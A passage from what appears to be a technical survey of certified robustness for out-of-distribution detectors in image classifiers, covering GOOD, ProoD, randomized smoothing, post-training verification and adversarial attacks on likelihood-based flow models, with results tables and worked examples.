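| CIFAR-10 | GOOD-40 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
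| CIFAR-10 | GOOD-80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | GOOD-100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

When the network classifies house numbers, its guaranteed detection of outliers is almost as good as detection without an attack. With GOOD-100, confidence averaged 91.5% on house numbers, while the certified upper bound on confidence around CIFAR-10 images averaged 14.5%. House numbers look so unlike other photographs that the network's output can be nearly constant around the outliers without affecting how it classifies house numbers.

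CIFAR-10 is much harder. GOOD-80's certified upper bound on confidence around CIFAR-100 images averaged 64.4%, almost the same as its average confidence on CIFAR-10 images, 64.1%. GOOD-80 is still provably more robust than outlier exposure in this test. It is unclear whether it is also more robust than ACET, because ACET's worst-case AUROC could be anywhere between 0% and 74.5%.

Certifying a larger share of the outliers gives a stronger guarantee but worsens detection of unattacked outliers. GOOD-100 has a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2% against CIFAR-100, but its AUROC without an attack is 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for a classifier trained without any outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD-80 the best compromise.

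Training with GOOD reduces accuracy far less than training to certify the labels of ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an earlier IBP classifier with labels certified at a radius of 2/255, which was 71.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, while GOOD-80 was 90.1% accurate at a slightly larger radius. The network only has to be nearly constant around an outlier to certify it, but certifying a label requires it to keep one class ahead of all the others throughout the ball, close to images of those other classes.

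The bounds can also be too loose to show how robust a detector is. A GOOD-100 classifier of handwritten digits, trained without letters, distinguished digits from letters with an AUROC of 99.0%. At a radius of 0.3, its adversarial AUROC was 53.8% and its guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3%, so the true worst case could lie anywhere between the two. Its average confidence on the letters was 27.1%, but the average upper bound on that confidence was 99.2%.

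### ProoD: a certified gate in front of an ordinary classifier

GOOD uses one network for both classification and certification, so the network has to be shallow enough for IBP. GOOD also has to bound the difference between every pair of logits, which means about 10,000 bounds for 100 classes. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

In ProoD, a small network called the discriminator estimates the probability p_in(x) that an input is ID. An ordinary classifier supplies the class probabilities p_f(y|x). The final probability of class y is

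p(y|x) = p_f(y|x) · p_in(x) + (1/K) · (1 − p_in(x)).

Like ProoD, CCU averages the classifier's prediction with the uniform distribution, but it takes the weights from Gaussian mixtures. ProoD takes them from a discriminator, a network that interval bound propagation (IBP) can certify for realistic photographs.

The ceiling follows in two steps. The classifier's probability p_f(y|x) can never exceed 1, so

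p(y|x) ≤ p_in(x) + (1/K)(1 − p_in(x)) = 1/K + ((K − 1)/K) · p_in(x).

If IBP proves that p_in is at most P everywhere in the ball, confidence is at most 1/K + ((K − 1)/K) · P. With ten classes and P = 0.2, the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The bound holds even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, so the classifier does not have to be certified and can have any architecture.

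The discriminator has five layers and a single output g(x), which it converts into a probability by p_in(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). Its training loss is

(1/N) Σ_i log( 1 + e^(−g(x_i)) ) + (1/M) Σ_j log( 1 + e^(ḡ(z_j)) ),

where ḡ(z) is the IBP upper bound on g in the ball around outlier z. One bound per outlier is enough, however many classes there are. The ID images x_i are not perturbed, because ProoD aims only to keep outliers from being accepted.

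After training the discriminator, Meinke and colleagues freeze it and train the classifier with outlier exposure, applying the loss to the combined output. On an ordinary outlier, the classifier's own confidence is usually low. If an attack raises it, the discriminator still limits the combined confidence. Adding the discriminator to an existing classifier without further training also works, but the guarantees are usually weaker.

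### Balancing ordinary detection against the guarantee

A discriminator conservative enough to give good guarantees also lowers the confidence on many ID images. To reduce this effect, Meinke and colleagues add a constant Δ to g before training the classifier. This multiplies the odds that an input is ID by e^Δ, which is about 20 for the Δ = 3 they use on CIFAR-10.

An invented example shows why the constant Δ weakens the guarantee. Suppose a ten-class classifier is 91% confident on an ID image for which p_in is 0.6, and the discriminator's upper bound around an outlier is 0.4. The final confidence is 58.6% on the ID image and at most 46.0% around the outlier, so the ID image is certain to score higher. With Δ = 3, the two discriminator values rise to 0.968 and 0.931. The final confidence on the ID image rises to 88.4%, but the upper bound around the outlier rises to 93.7%, so the ID image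 is no longer guaranteed to score higher.

The formula also limits what ProoD can guarantee. An ID image x scores above the ceiling around an outlier only if

p_in(x) · (Conf_f(x) − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K) > P,

where Conf_f(x) is the classifier's own confidence. The fraction after p_in(x) is never greater than 1. The guaranteed AUROC of the combined model therefore cannot exceed that of the discriminator alone, and a better classifier can only close the gap between the two.

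The researchers tested ten discriminator designs with five to eight layers and found no correlation between size and guaranteed AUROC. They kept a small one that takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for the GOOD network.

### Low confidence far from the training data

ProoD also avoids the overconfidence that ordinary ReLU networks show far from their training data. The output layer of the discriminator computes

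g(x) = Σ_j w_j h_j(x) + b,

where the h_j are the outputs of the ReLU units in the layer before it. ProoD forces every weight w_j to be negative by writing it as −e^(v_j) and training v_j.

The proof follows an input outwards along a ray from the origin, as in the overconfidence theorem of Hein and colleagues. Beyond some distance, each h_j changes at a constant rate. That rate cannot be negative, because h_j would then eventually fall below zero, which is impossible for a ReLU output. If at least one h_j keeps growing, its negative weight makes g decrease without bound. The discriminator's probability then tends to zero and the final confidence to 1/K, however confident the classifier becomes.

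Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 3 and that only one unit grows, with a weight of −0.5. When its output is 6, g is 0 and p_in is 0.5. When its output is 20, g is −7 and p_in is below 0.001, so the confidence ceiling for ten classes is 10.1%. With a positive weight, the same growth would push p_in, the discriminator's probability that the input is ID, toward 1.

The theorem does not cover directions in which none of the h_j grows, because g then stays constant. Meinke and colleagues used gradient ascent to search for directions in which the discriminator's probability would stay high. The probability fell to zero in all 100 directions they tried. Requiring negative weights had no noticeable effect on accuracy or detection.

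### What ProoD guarantees in practice

Meinke and colleagues trained on OpenImages photographs as the outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained a classifier on Restricted ImageNet, which contains full-size photographs of nine types of animal, and used the remaining ImageNet pictures as outliers. The radius was 0.01 throughout. These are AUROC values in per cent, with outlier exposure under attack in the last column:

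| Classifier | OOD images | ProoD, no attack | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed | Outlier exposure, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 100.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred noise | 99.9 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 0.2 |
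| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 0.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 0.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 0.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 1.8 |

ProoD's accuracy was 94.99% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.91% for outlier exposure and 87.39% for a GOOD-80 model retrained on the same outliers. On Restricted ImageNet, ProoD was 97.25% accurate and outlier exposure 97.10%. ProoD also detected ordinary outliers about as well as outlier exposure did, although it was 1.3 points worse on CIFAR-100.

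The attacked and guaranteed figures in this table differ by at most 1.4 points, so a better attack could hardly change the results. The gap was much larger for the retrained GOOD-80, with 76.8% under attack and 43.4% guaranteed against house numbers. ProoD's gap is smaller partly because its discriminator is shallow and trained to have tight bounds. Meinke and colleagues also point out that GOOD is harder to attack, because the attacker has to raise the confidence in an essentially random class. GOOD-80's true worst case might therefore be well below 76.8%.

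ProoD's certified part, the discriminator, is a weak detector by itself. Nearly all of ProoD's good performance on unaltered images comes from the classifier, which an attacker can fool. With house numbers as the outliers, the discriminator alone had an AUROC of 72.6% on unaltered images and a guaranteed AUROC of 65.6%. Adding the classifier raised the AUROC on unaltered images to 98.3% but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 53.3%.

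The best guarantees are for Restricted ImageNet, even though its images have many more pixels for an attacker to change. Animals are easier to tell from cars and aircraft than CIFAR-10 classes are from CIFAR-100 classes. Flowers were harder to certify, and Meinke and colleagues suggest this is because some of the animal pictures show insects on flowers. The number of pixels apparently matters less for certification than how similar the ID and OOD images are.

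### How much protection the numbers represent

The proof rules out every attack within the ball, including attacks not yet invented and those with unlimited computing power. It also cannot result from gradient masking, because IBP does not search for a bad input.

A guaranteed AUROC near 50% is close to chance. A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUROC of 50% under the usual rule that ties count half, and no attack can lower it. ProoD's guaranteed 46.1% against CIFAR-100 is below that. Bitterwolf and colleagues also computed a stricter AUROC that gives no credit for ties, and none of their published figures changed, so GOOD did not benefit from ties. The guaranteed figure is meaningful only alongside the ordinary AUROC, which is 89.8% for ProoD but would still be 50% for a constant detector.

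An attack can disrupt the ranking of images less with ProoD than with outlier exposure alone. Attacked images of house numbers outscore about half of the CIFAR-10 images with ProoD, rather than practically all of them. This improvement is still not enough for a detector with a fixed threshold.

At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the attack raised ProoD's FPR95 on house numbers from 9.1% to 100%, so the detector accepted every altered image. This is consistent with an AUROC of 54%, because an altered image is accepted if it outscores the least confident 5% of ID images, even if it scores below half of the other ID images. The guaranteed FPR95 was between 99.9% and 100% on all the OOD sets in the table.

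GOOD-80 did better against the actual attacks, which raised its FPR95 on house numbers only from 26.8% to 48.8%, but its guaranteed FPR95 was also 100%. The lowest guaranteed FPR95 that Meinke and colleagues report is 63.7%, for the discriminator alone on cars. The discriminator accepted 51.7% of the cars even when they were unaltered, so it would be of little use as a detector. So none of the methods they tested had a useful bound on FPR95 under attack.

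A low upper bound on an outlier image's confidence can be misleading. A bound of 28% guarantees that the detector will reject the image only if the rejection threshold is at least 28%. Raising the threshold guarantees rejection for more outlier images, but the detector then also rejects more in-distribution images.

### What the proof leaves uncovered

A confidence bound certified for a radius of 0.01 does not cover a change of 0.02. A separate bound can be computed for the same network over a larger radius, but it is usually weaker. At 8/255, about three times the training radius, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell modestly, from 53.3% to 46.9% against house numbers and from 46.1% to 39.2% against CIFAR-100. ATOM and ACET, retrained at 0.01, had adversarial AUROCs of at most 1.5% on the same two OOD sets.

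GOOD's guarantees also weaken gradually as the radius grows. For GOOD-80 against CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUROC fell from 42.3% at a radius of 0.01 to 32.6% at 0.03. ACET's adversarial AUROC in the same test fell from 74.5% to 34.5%, slightly below GOOD-80's 36.0%. Training against attacks at one radius gave ACET an advantage only near that radius.

Turning one black pixel white takes an image outside the l-infinity ball, although the image as a whole barely changes. A slight rotation does the same, which is why the image edits of Yoon and colleagues could fool GOOD without contradicting its proof. Meinke and colleagues say that ProoD's general design could handle other limits on the attacker, but would need a method other than IBP to do so.

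One alternative is a network whose output never changes by more than the Euclidean distance its input moves. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses such networks to bound AUROC from the scores on unaltered images, without running an attack. If an attacker can move every input by up to ε, each score changes by at most ε, so the gap between an ID and an OOD score shrinks by at most 2ε.

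Neither GOOD nor ProoD provides a guarantee for perturbed ID images. An attacker may still be able to make the detector reject an ID image or make the classifier mislabel it. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) reduced a ProoD classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.46% to 2.69% with changes of up to 2/255 to the images.

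ProoD can use an adversarially trained classifier instead. As in CCU, the averaging never changes the predicted class, so the combined model keeps that classifier's robust accuracy. Meinke and colleagues tried this with a classifier whose robust accuracy was 58.5% at 8/255. Against house numbers, adding the discriminator left the adversarial AUROC almost unchanged at 84.5%, and the guaranteed AUROC was only 17.9%. The guarantee is probably weaker because adversarially trained classifiers tend to be less confident on ID images, so fewer of those images score above the ceilings. The combined model still has no certificate for perturbed ID images.

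For uniform noise, ProoD's adversarial AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 94.7%, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 35.0%. The gap comes from the guarantee's assumption that an attacker can make the classifier completely certain. IBP doesn't cause it, since the discriminator alone scored 46.7% on both measures. Attacks on noise usually failed to make the classifier completely certain at a radius of 0.01, even with plain outlier exposure. Either the classifier is robust near noise or the attacks were too weak, and Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack might lower the 94.7%.

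The guarantees also depend on the OOD images in the test. For the same CIFAR-10 model, the guaranteed AUROC ranged from 35.0% on noise to 82.2% on crops of scenes. Each ceiling applies only to the ball around one image, so the average from these tests is not guaranteed to hold for other kinds of outliers.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that interval bound propagation (IBP) with careful rounding gives a valid range for the exact output. However, the deployed network may add the same numbers in a different order, and its rounded output can then fall outside that range. These errors are normally tiny, but a strict guarantee has to account for them, especially when the upper bound on confidence is just below the threshold.

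### Attempts to improve on ProoD

Franco and colleagues kept ProoD's discriminator and put a denoiser, a diffusion model, in front of the classifier. It adds noise to the image and then removes it in a single step, which can also remove an attacker's pattern. For CIFAR-10, the adversarial AUROC averaged over several OOD sets rose from 64.22% to 83.24%. The guaranteed AUROC for the l-infinity ball barely changed, at 59.53% compared with 59.56%.

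This fits the formula for the ceiling, which uses the worst case for the classifier, so making the classifier harder to fool does not change the ceiling. Franco and colleagues note that the denoiser's randomness disturbs the gradients and makes standard attacks much less effective, so a stronger attack might remove part of the gain in adversarial AUROC.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no detector with higher guaranteed AUROCs than GOOD or ProoD for perturbed outlier images in these tests. Research on IBP training continues, for example in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), but that work concerns classifiers that must keep the correct label. Several recent detectors do have proofs, but for other problems:

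- *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest training example. Its guarantee of detecting adversarial examples requires the perturbation to exceed a minimum size, whereas ProoD's guarantee covers every perturbation up to a maximum size.
- *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) certifies that a detector will catch adversarial examples. The proof is unconditional only if the exact limit on how fast the network's output can change is known.
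- *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) deals with detectors that keep learning from the inputs they accept. Its certificates limit how many outliers contaminate this process and how often the detector raises false alarms. In a test where the attacker moved the features of outliers towards those of ID examples, the certificates held at every strength, but the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

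## Certificates from random noise and from verification after training

GOOD and ProoD get their guarantees from special training, but researchers can also certify detectors that weren't trained with certification in mind. One method combines the detector's scores on many noisy copies of the input, because the noise limits how fast the combined score can change. The other leaves the detector unchanged and uses far more computation to bound its output.

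### Percentiles of noisy scores

Randomised smoothing replaces a score s(x) with a summary of the scores s(x + g), where g is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median. The method was designed for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image, but the result holds for any function that returns a number, including an OOD score.

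Let q_p(x) be the value that a share p of the noisy scores around x do not exceed. For every change δ with a Euclidean length of at most R,

q_a(x) ≤ median at x + δ ≤ q_b(x), with a = Φ(−R/σ) and b = Φ(R/σ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. If R equals σ, then a = Φ(−1) = 15.9% and b = Φ(1) = 84.1%. The attacker can therefore move the median no further than the 16th or 84th percentile of the scores around the original image.

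The proof uses the share P of noisy copies that score at most c. When the image moves, σ · Φ⁻¹(P) changes by at most the distance moved, however irregular the score is. If c is the 84.1st percentile of the original scores, Φ⁻¹(P) starts at 1. After a move of length σ, it is still at least 0, so at least half of the new copies score c or less, and the new median is at most c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector accepts an image when the median score of its noisy copies is at least 5, and that σ is 0.25. If the scores for a chimpanzee photograph have a median of 3 and an 84th percentile of 4.2, no change of length 0.25 or less can get the photograph accepted. If the 84th percentile were 5.6, there would be no guarantee. Likewise, if the lower percentile for an in-distribution (ID) image is above 5, no such change can get the image rejected. GOOD and ProoD have no such guarantee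 for ID images.

The mean score over the noisy copies also has a certificate, but it depends on the range of possible scores. A few extreme scores can move a mean a long way, so the bound is useless for a score without fixed limits, such as the energy score. The mean works well for confidence, which always lies between 0 and 1. If the average probability of a class over the noisy copies is p, no change of length R to the input can raise it above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).

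### What the noise costs

The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can compute the percentiles exactly. Chiang and colleagues estimate them from 2,000 noisy copies and add a safety margin. The 84.1th percentile of 2,000 scores, for example, is roughly the 1,683rd smallest, but to be 99.9% sure of not underestimating the true percentile, one would use about the 1,735th. Certifying an image takes 2,000 times as much computation as scoring it once. The certificate applies only to the smoothed detector, so a deployed system also has to run the noisy copies.

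The certified region is an l2 ball, so it covers a large change to one pixel value better than small changes to all of them. With R = 0.25, an attacker may change one pixel value by 0.25, far more than GOOD's l-infinity limit of 0.01 allows. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives an l2 distance of 0.55. Covering that change with σ = 0.25 requires the 98.7th percentile. Stoica and colleagues set σ to 0.1 in ROSS, which uses a median without claiming a certificate. At that σ, the required percentile is so high that fewer than one noisy copy in 60 million exceeds it.

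More noise makes a given radius easier to certify but hides more of the image. Chiang and colleagues found that smoothing with σ = 0.25 reduced an object detector's average precision (a combined measure of missed objects and false boxes) from 48.7% to 9.5%. Removing most of the noise from each copy before running the detector raised it to 32.0%. The certified average precision for changes of length up to 0.36 was only 4.2%. An actual attack reduced the share of objects found by just 1.1%, which the researchers take as a sign that the certificate is loose. However, their attack estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies, so it may have been weak.

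### Stable decisions that are wrong

Kopetzki and colleagues applied smoothing to four Dirichlet-based models, which predict a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of them. A widely spread distribution means high uncertainty. The models were Posterior Network (PostNet), PriorNet, DDNet and EvNet, and only PriorNet was trained on outliers.

The researchers attacked the models without smoothing, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data and altering images of house numbers, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. With a limit of 0.5, AUROC fell from 87.0% to 33.5% for PostNet, from 62.4% to 14.8% for PriorNet, from 87.0% to 26.2% for DDNet and from 88.0% to 47.9% for EvNet. Even a limit of 0.1 lowered each model's AUROC by between 8 and 16 points.

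For the certificates, Kopetzki and colleagues chose a threshold for each model that gave the most accurate decisions on validation data. They then smoothed the decision itself, taking a majority vote over the noisy copies. The table gives the share of images with a correct and certified decision, in per cent, and the average certified radius in brackets:

| Model | Noise | CIFAR-10 certified as ID | House numbers certified as OOD |
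|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.1 | 23.6 (0.17) | 99.3 (0.23) |
| PostNet | 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 (1.37) |
| PriorNet | 0.1 | 83.2 (0.26) | 3.7 (0.10) |
| PriorNet | 0.5 | 100.0 (1.47) | 0.0 |
| DDNet | 0.1 | 63.7 (0.24) | 27.9 (0.17) |
| DDNet | 0.5 | 53.0 (0.32) | 77.6 (0.58) |
| EvNet | 0.1 | 53.2 (0.15) | 54.9 (0.11) |
| EvNet | 0.5 | 13.1 (0.14) | 94.3 (0.59) |

At a noise level of 0.5, PostNet rejected everything and PriorNet accepted everything. Both had large certified radii because their decisions never changed. PostNet wrongly rejected every CIFAR-10 image, and the certificates for those rejections had an average radius of 1.30, almost as large as the 1.37 for its correct rejections. A certified radius is therefore informative only together with the share of correct decisions on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

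Training on noisy images made most of the models more balanced. At a noise level of 0.2, PostNet's share of correct certificates rose from 22.2% to 51.8% for the CIFAR-10 images and fell from 99.2% to 92.9% for the house numbers. PriorNet instead went from accepting almost everything to rejecting almost everything. No setting worked equally well for both kinds of image.

These figures come from the study's first version, from 2020. In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues report that median smoothing made the models significantly more robust, while adversarial training had only a minor effect. Meinke and colleagues object that smoothed Dirichlet-based models have a much lower AUROC than the best detectors, even without an attack.

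### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Franco and colleagues built the detector DISTRO by adding diffusion-denoised smoothing to ProoD. This kind of smoothing recovers much of the performance that an ordinary classifier loses on noisy images. DISTRO scales each noisy image to match the noise level that a pretrained diffusion model expects at one of its steps, then denoises it only once, because repeated denoising would let the model add content that was not in the original.

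Denoising improved the certificates for class labels. With σ = 0.12, the share of CIFAR-10 images with a correct, certified label rose from 33.9% for ProoD to 82.8% for DISTRO. With σ = 0.25, it rose from 13.5% to 65.6%. These figures count any certified radius above zero. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a failure probability of 0.001. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius they could certify at σ = 0.12 is about 0.38, which is too small to cover a change of 0.01 to every pixel value.

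Certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 100 million passes through the denoiser and the classifier. The paper gives no running times.

The certificate for OOD detection is much less convincing. Let p be the largest average class probability over the noisy copies. For p above 50%, Franco and colleagues prove that

confidence ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p) for every change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

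At p = 60% and σ = 0.12, the ceiling is 80.2% and the radius is 0.03. Once p exceeds about 66%, the ceiling is above 100% and does not limit the confidence. At 50% or below, where a good detector should place most outliers, the theorem gives no ceiling. The researchers give these images a score of 0, as if an attacker could never raise their confidence.

They then compute an AUROC from these values for both ID and OOD images. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO gets 89.0% and ProoD gets 52.4%, but neither figure is a guaranteed AUROC in the sense used for GOOD and ProoD. The radius differs from image to image, the zeros are not proven upper bounds, and the formula also raises the scores of confident ID images. ATOM has the highest value, 97.2%, although an l-infinity attack at 0.01 reduced its ordinary AUROC to 44.7% in the same study.

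The bound on the mean given earlier holds for every p, so it gives a sound ceiling on the smoothed confidence at a fixed radius. With σ = 0.12 and a radius of 0.06, an outlier with an average confidence of 30% can reach at most 49.0%. Comparing such ceilings with the smoothed confidence on unaltered ID images would give a true lower bound on the worst-case AUROC, apart from sampling error.

DISTRO's advantage under actual attacks also depends on the models. With the pretrained models, it raised ProoD's adversarial AUROC by 19 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Franco and colleagues retrained all the methods on the same type of network, the gain fell to 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100.

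Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) combine smoothing certificates with uncertainty estimates in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*. *Beyond Classification* (2025) examines diffusion-denoised smoothing at other noise levels, under other attacks and on tasks besides classification.

### Bounding a network after training

A verifier takes a trained network and tries to prove an upper bound on its output without adding noise. Interval bounds require the least computation, but they are usually too loose to prove anything about networks trained without them. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) tightens such bounds by restoring some of the links between layers that a layer-by-layer calculation discards.

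In the earlier two-neuron example of interval bounds, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the neurons compute a = 2x₁ − x₂ and b = 2x₁ + x₂. The true maximum of a − b is −0.8, but interval bounds give an upper bound of −0.4.

Like interval bounds, the verifier lets a and b vary freely within their ranges, but it attaches a price λ to any mismatch with the inputs. It adds up two separate maxima:

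max over a and b of (1 − λ)(a − b) + max over x₁ and x₂ of λ(−2x₂).

The sum is a valid upper bound for any λ, because the λ term is zero when a and b match the inputs. The bound is −0.4 with λ = 0, −0.6 with λ = 0.5, and −0.8, the exact value, with λ = 1. For a real network, the verifier uses multipliers like λ at every layer and adjusts them by gradient descent to tighten the bound. If it stops early, the bound is looser but still valid.

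In theory, Lagrange multipliers that are arbitrary functions of a layer's values can make the upper bound exact. Finding them is intractable in general, so Berrada and colleagues mostly use simple linear ones. The last step, from logits to probabilities, has an exact solution that takes time proportional to 3^K for K classes. 3^K is 59,049 for ten classes and about 5 × 10^47 for 100, which rules out the exact solution for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

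They tested a Bayesian network and several dropout networks, whose confidence is an average over many random versions of the network. The OOD images were handwritten letters for the digit classifiers and CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table gives AUROC in per cent and the median time per image, which includes computing the initial bounds:

| Network | Radius (l-infinity) | Guaranteed, bounds alone | Guaranteed, full verifier | Attacked | Seconds |
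|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Bayesian | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 | 79 |
| Digits, Bayesian | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 | 75 |
| Digits, dropout | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 | 106 |
| Digits, dropout | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, smallest dropout | 0.001 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, largest dropout | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 | 420 |

The verifier produced guarantees for dropout networks where the initial bounds had given none. Guaranteed and adversarial AUROC still differ widely, by 38 points for the largest CIFAR-10 network. GOOD-80 had a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% on the same pair of datasets, with a gap of only 6 points at a radius ten times as large. The attack on the Bayesian network must also have missed some of the worst images, because a larger radius cannot make a fixed network more robust.

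Berrada and colleagues also verified a small digit classifier trained with ACET. When each pixel value could change by any amount up to 0.04, the initial bounds guaranteed an AUROC of only 5.4%. The full verifier guaranteed 23.2%, but only when the changes were random noise that averages zero and is independent for each pixel value, which excludes the coordinated patterns an attacker would use.

The guarantees are weaker than GOOD's largely because these networks were not trained to be easy to bound. GOOD adapts the weights to the proof method during training, whereas an ACET model's proven upper bound on confidence can be high even where the true maximum is low. Berrada and colleagues note that their results depend heavily on the initial bounds for each layer. Meinke and colleagues likewise judged the guarantees from IBP training significantly better than those a general verifier had obtained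 for ACET models.

### What each certificate covers

| | Interval bounds with special training | Smoothing | Verification after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | l-infinity ball | l2 ball | l-infinity ball in these tests |
| Certainty | certain, apart from rounding | high probability | certain, apart from rounding |
| What it applies to | a shallow network trained for the purpose | the smoothed version of any detector | small existing networks |
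| Work per image | about two forward passes | 2,000 to 10,000 forward passes in these tests | 1 to 7 minutes in the l-infinity tests |

Smoothing is the only practical method of the three for a large pretrained detector, and it also covers altered ID images. ProoD gives stronger guarantees against attacks that change every pixel value slightly, and does so with a tiny fraction of the computation, if its small discriminator can be trained on suitable outliers. Verification after training is most useful for a small network that can't be retrained, at radii well below those of GOOD and ProoD.

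## Attacks on likelihood, reconstruction and generative-classifier detectors

Most of the detectors so far score inputs with a classifier, which learns only what separates its classes. A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, so it should give a chimpanzee photograph a low probability even if it has never seen an outlier. CCU applies this idea with Gaussian mixtures, whose densities are simple enough to bound. Deep generative models describe images far better, but their densities are much harder to bound.

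### House numbers that look likelier than the training data

A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training makes the z of real images follow a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The detection score is the log-likelihood:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN instead predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities. Researchers usually report bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower value means the image is more likely under the model.

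Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10. The model gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers, which averaged 2.39 bits per dimension, than to CIFAR-10 test images, which averaged 3.46. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, a model that rebuilds images from random codes, also gave house numbers the higher likelihoods. A Glow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers.

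For flows with a constant determinant, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. The effect of variance can be seen in a Gaussian model whose 3,072 values are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical sample has a log-density 1,536 nats (natural-log units) below that of the all-zero image, although the model would almost never generate anything close to that image. Halving the contrast of a typical sample raises its log-density by 1,152 nats. Smooth, low-contrast images can therefore have higher density than images from the training distribution, even when the model's density is exactly right.

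What an image depicts has little effect on its total log-likelihood. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) that knowing which of C classes an image belongs to saves at most log₂ C bits when encoding it. For ten classes, that is 3.3 bits out of about 10,600 for a CIFAR-10 image. A model can therefore reach an excellent likelihood by predicting textures and edges while learning almost nothing about objects.

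### Small changes that move a flow's likelihood

An attacker can also shift the likelihood of a given image. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, ran PGD on the log-likelihood itself. The table gives average bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images after an attack that makes them look unlikely. The columns are for Glow models trained on ordinary images, on perturbed images and on an equal mix:

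| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary | Perturbed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 1/255 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 2/255 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4/255 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 8/255 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

RealNVP, another flow, was also vulnerable. On photographs of faces, an attack at 8/255 raised its average from 2.9 to 24.9 bits, while random noise of the same size raised it only to 5.8.

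These figures all describe ID images that a detector would wrongly reject. For the opposite attack, which makes noise look ID, Pope and colleagues show individual examples but report no AUROC. In one, the altered noise reached 4.2 bits, still less likely than the average test image at 3.4. A detector might still accept it if the likelihoods of real images vary widely enough. An attacker who is free to choose the image could more easily use an unaltered house number, which already gets a higher likelihood than most CIFAR-10 images.

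A flow with a single input shows where the sensitivity comes from. Moving x from 0 to 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.005 if f(x) = x, but by 0.5 if f(x) = 10x. The second flow suits data that vary little, and its stretching of the input increases the determinant term in the likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues note that this term encourages sensitivity to the input, whereas regularisation normally discourages it. Pope and colleagues similarly prove that, for Gaussian models, the most damaging change of a given length from the mean lies along the direction in which the data vary least. In photographs, fine grain is such a direction because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal.

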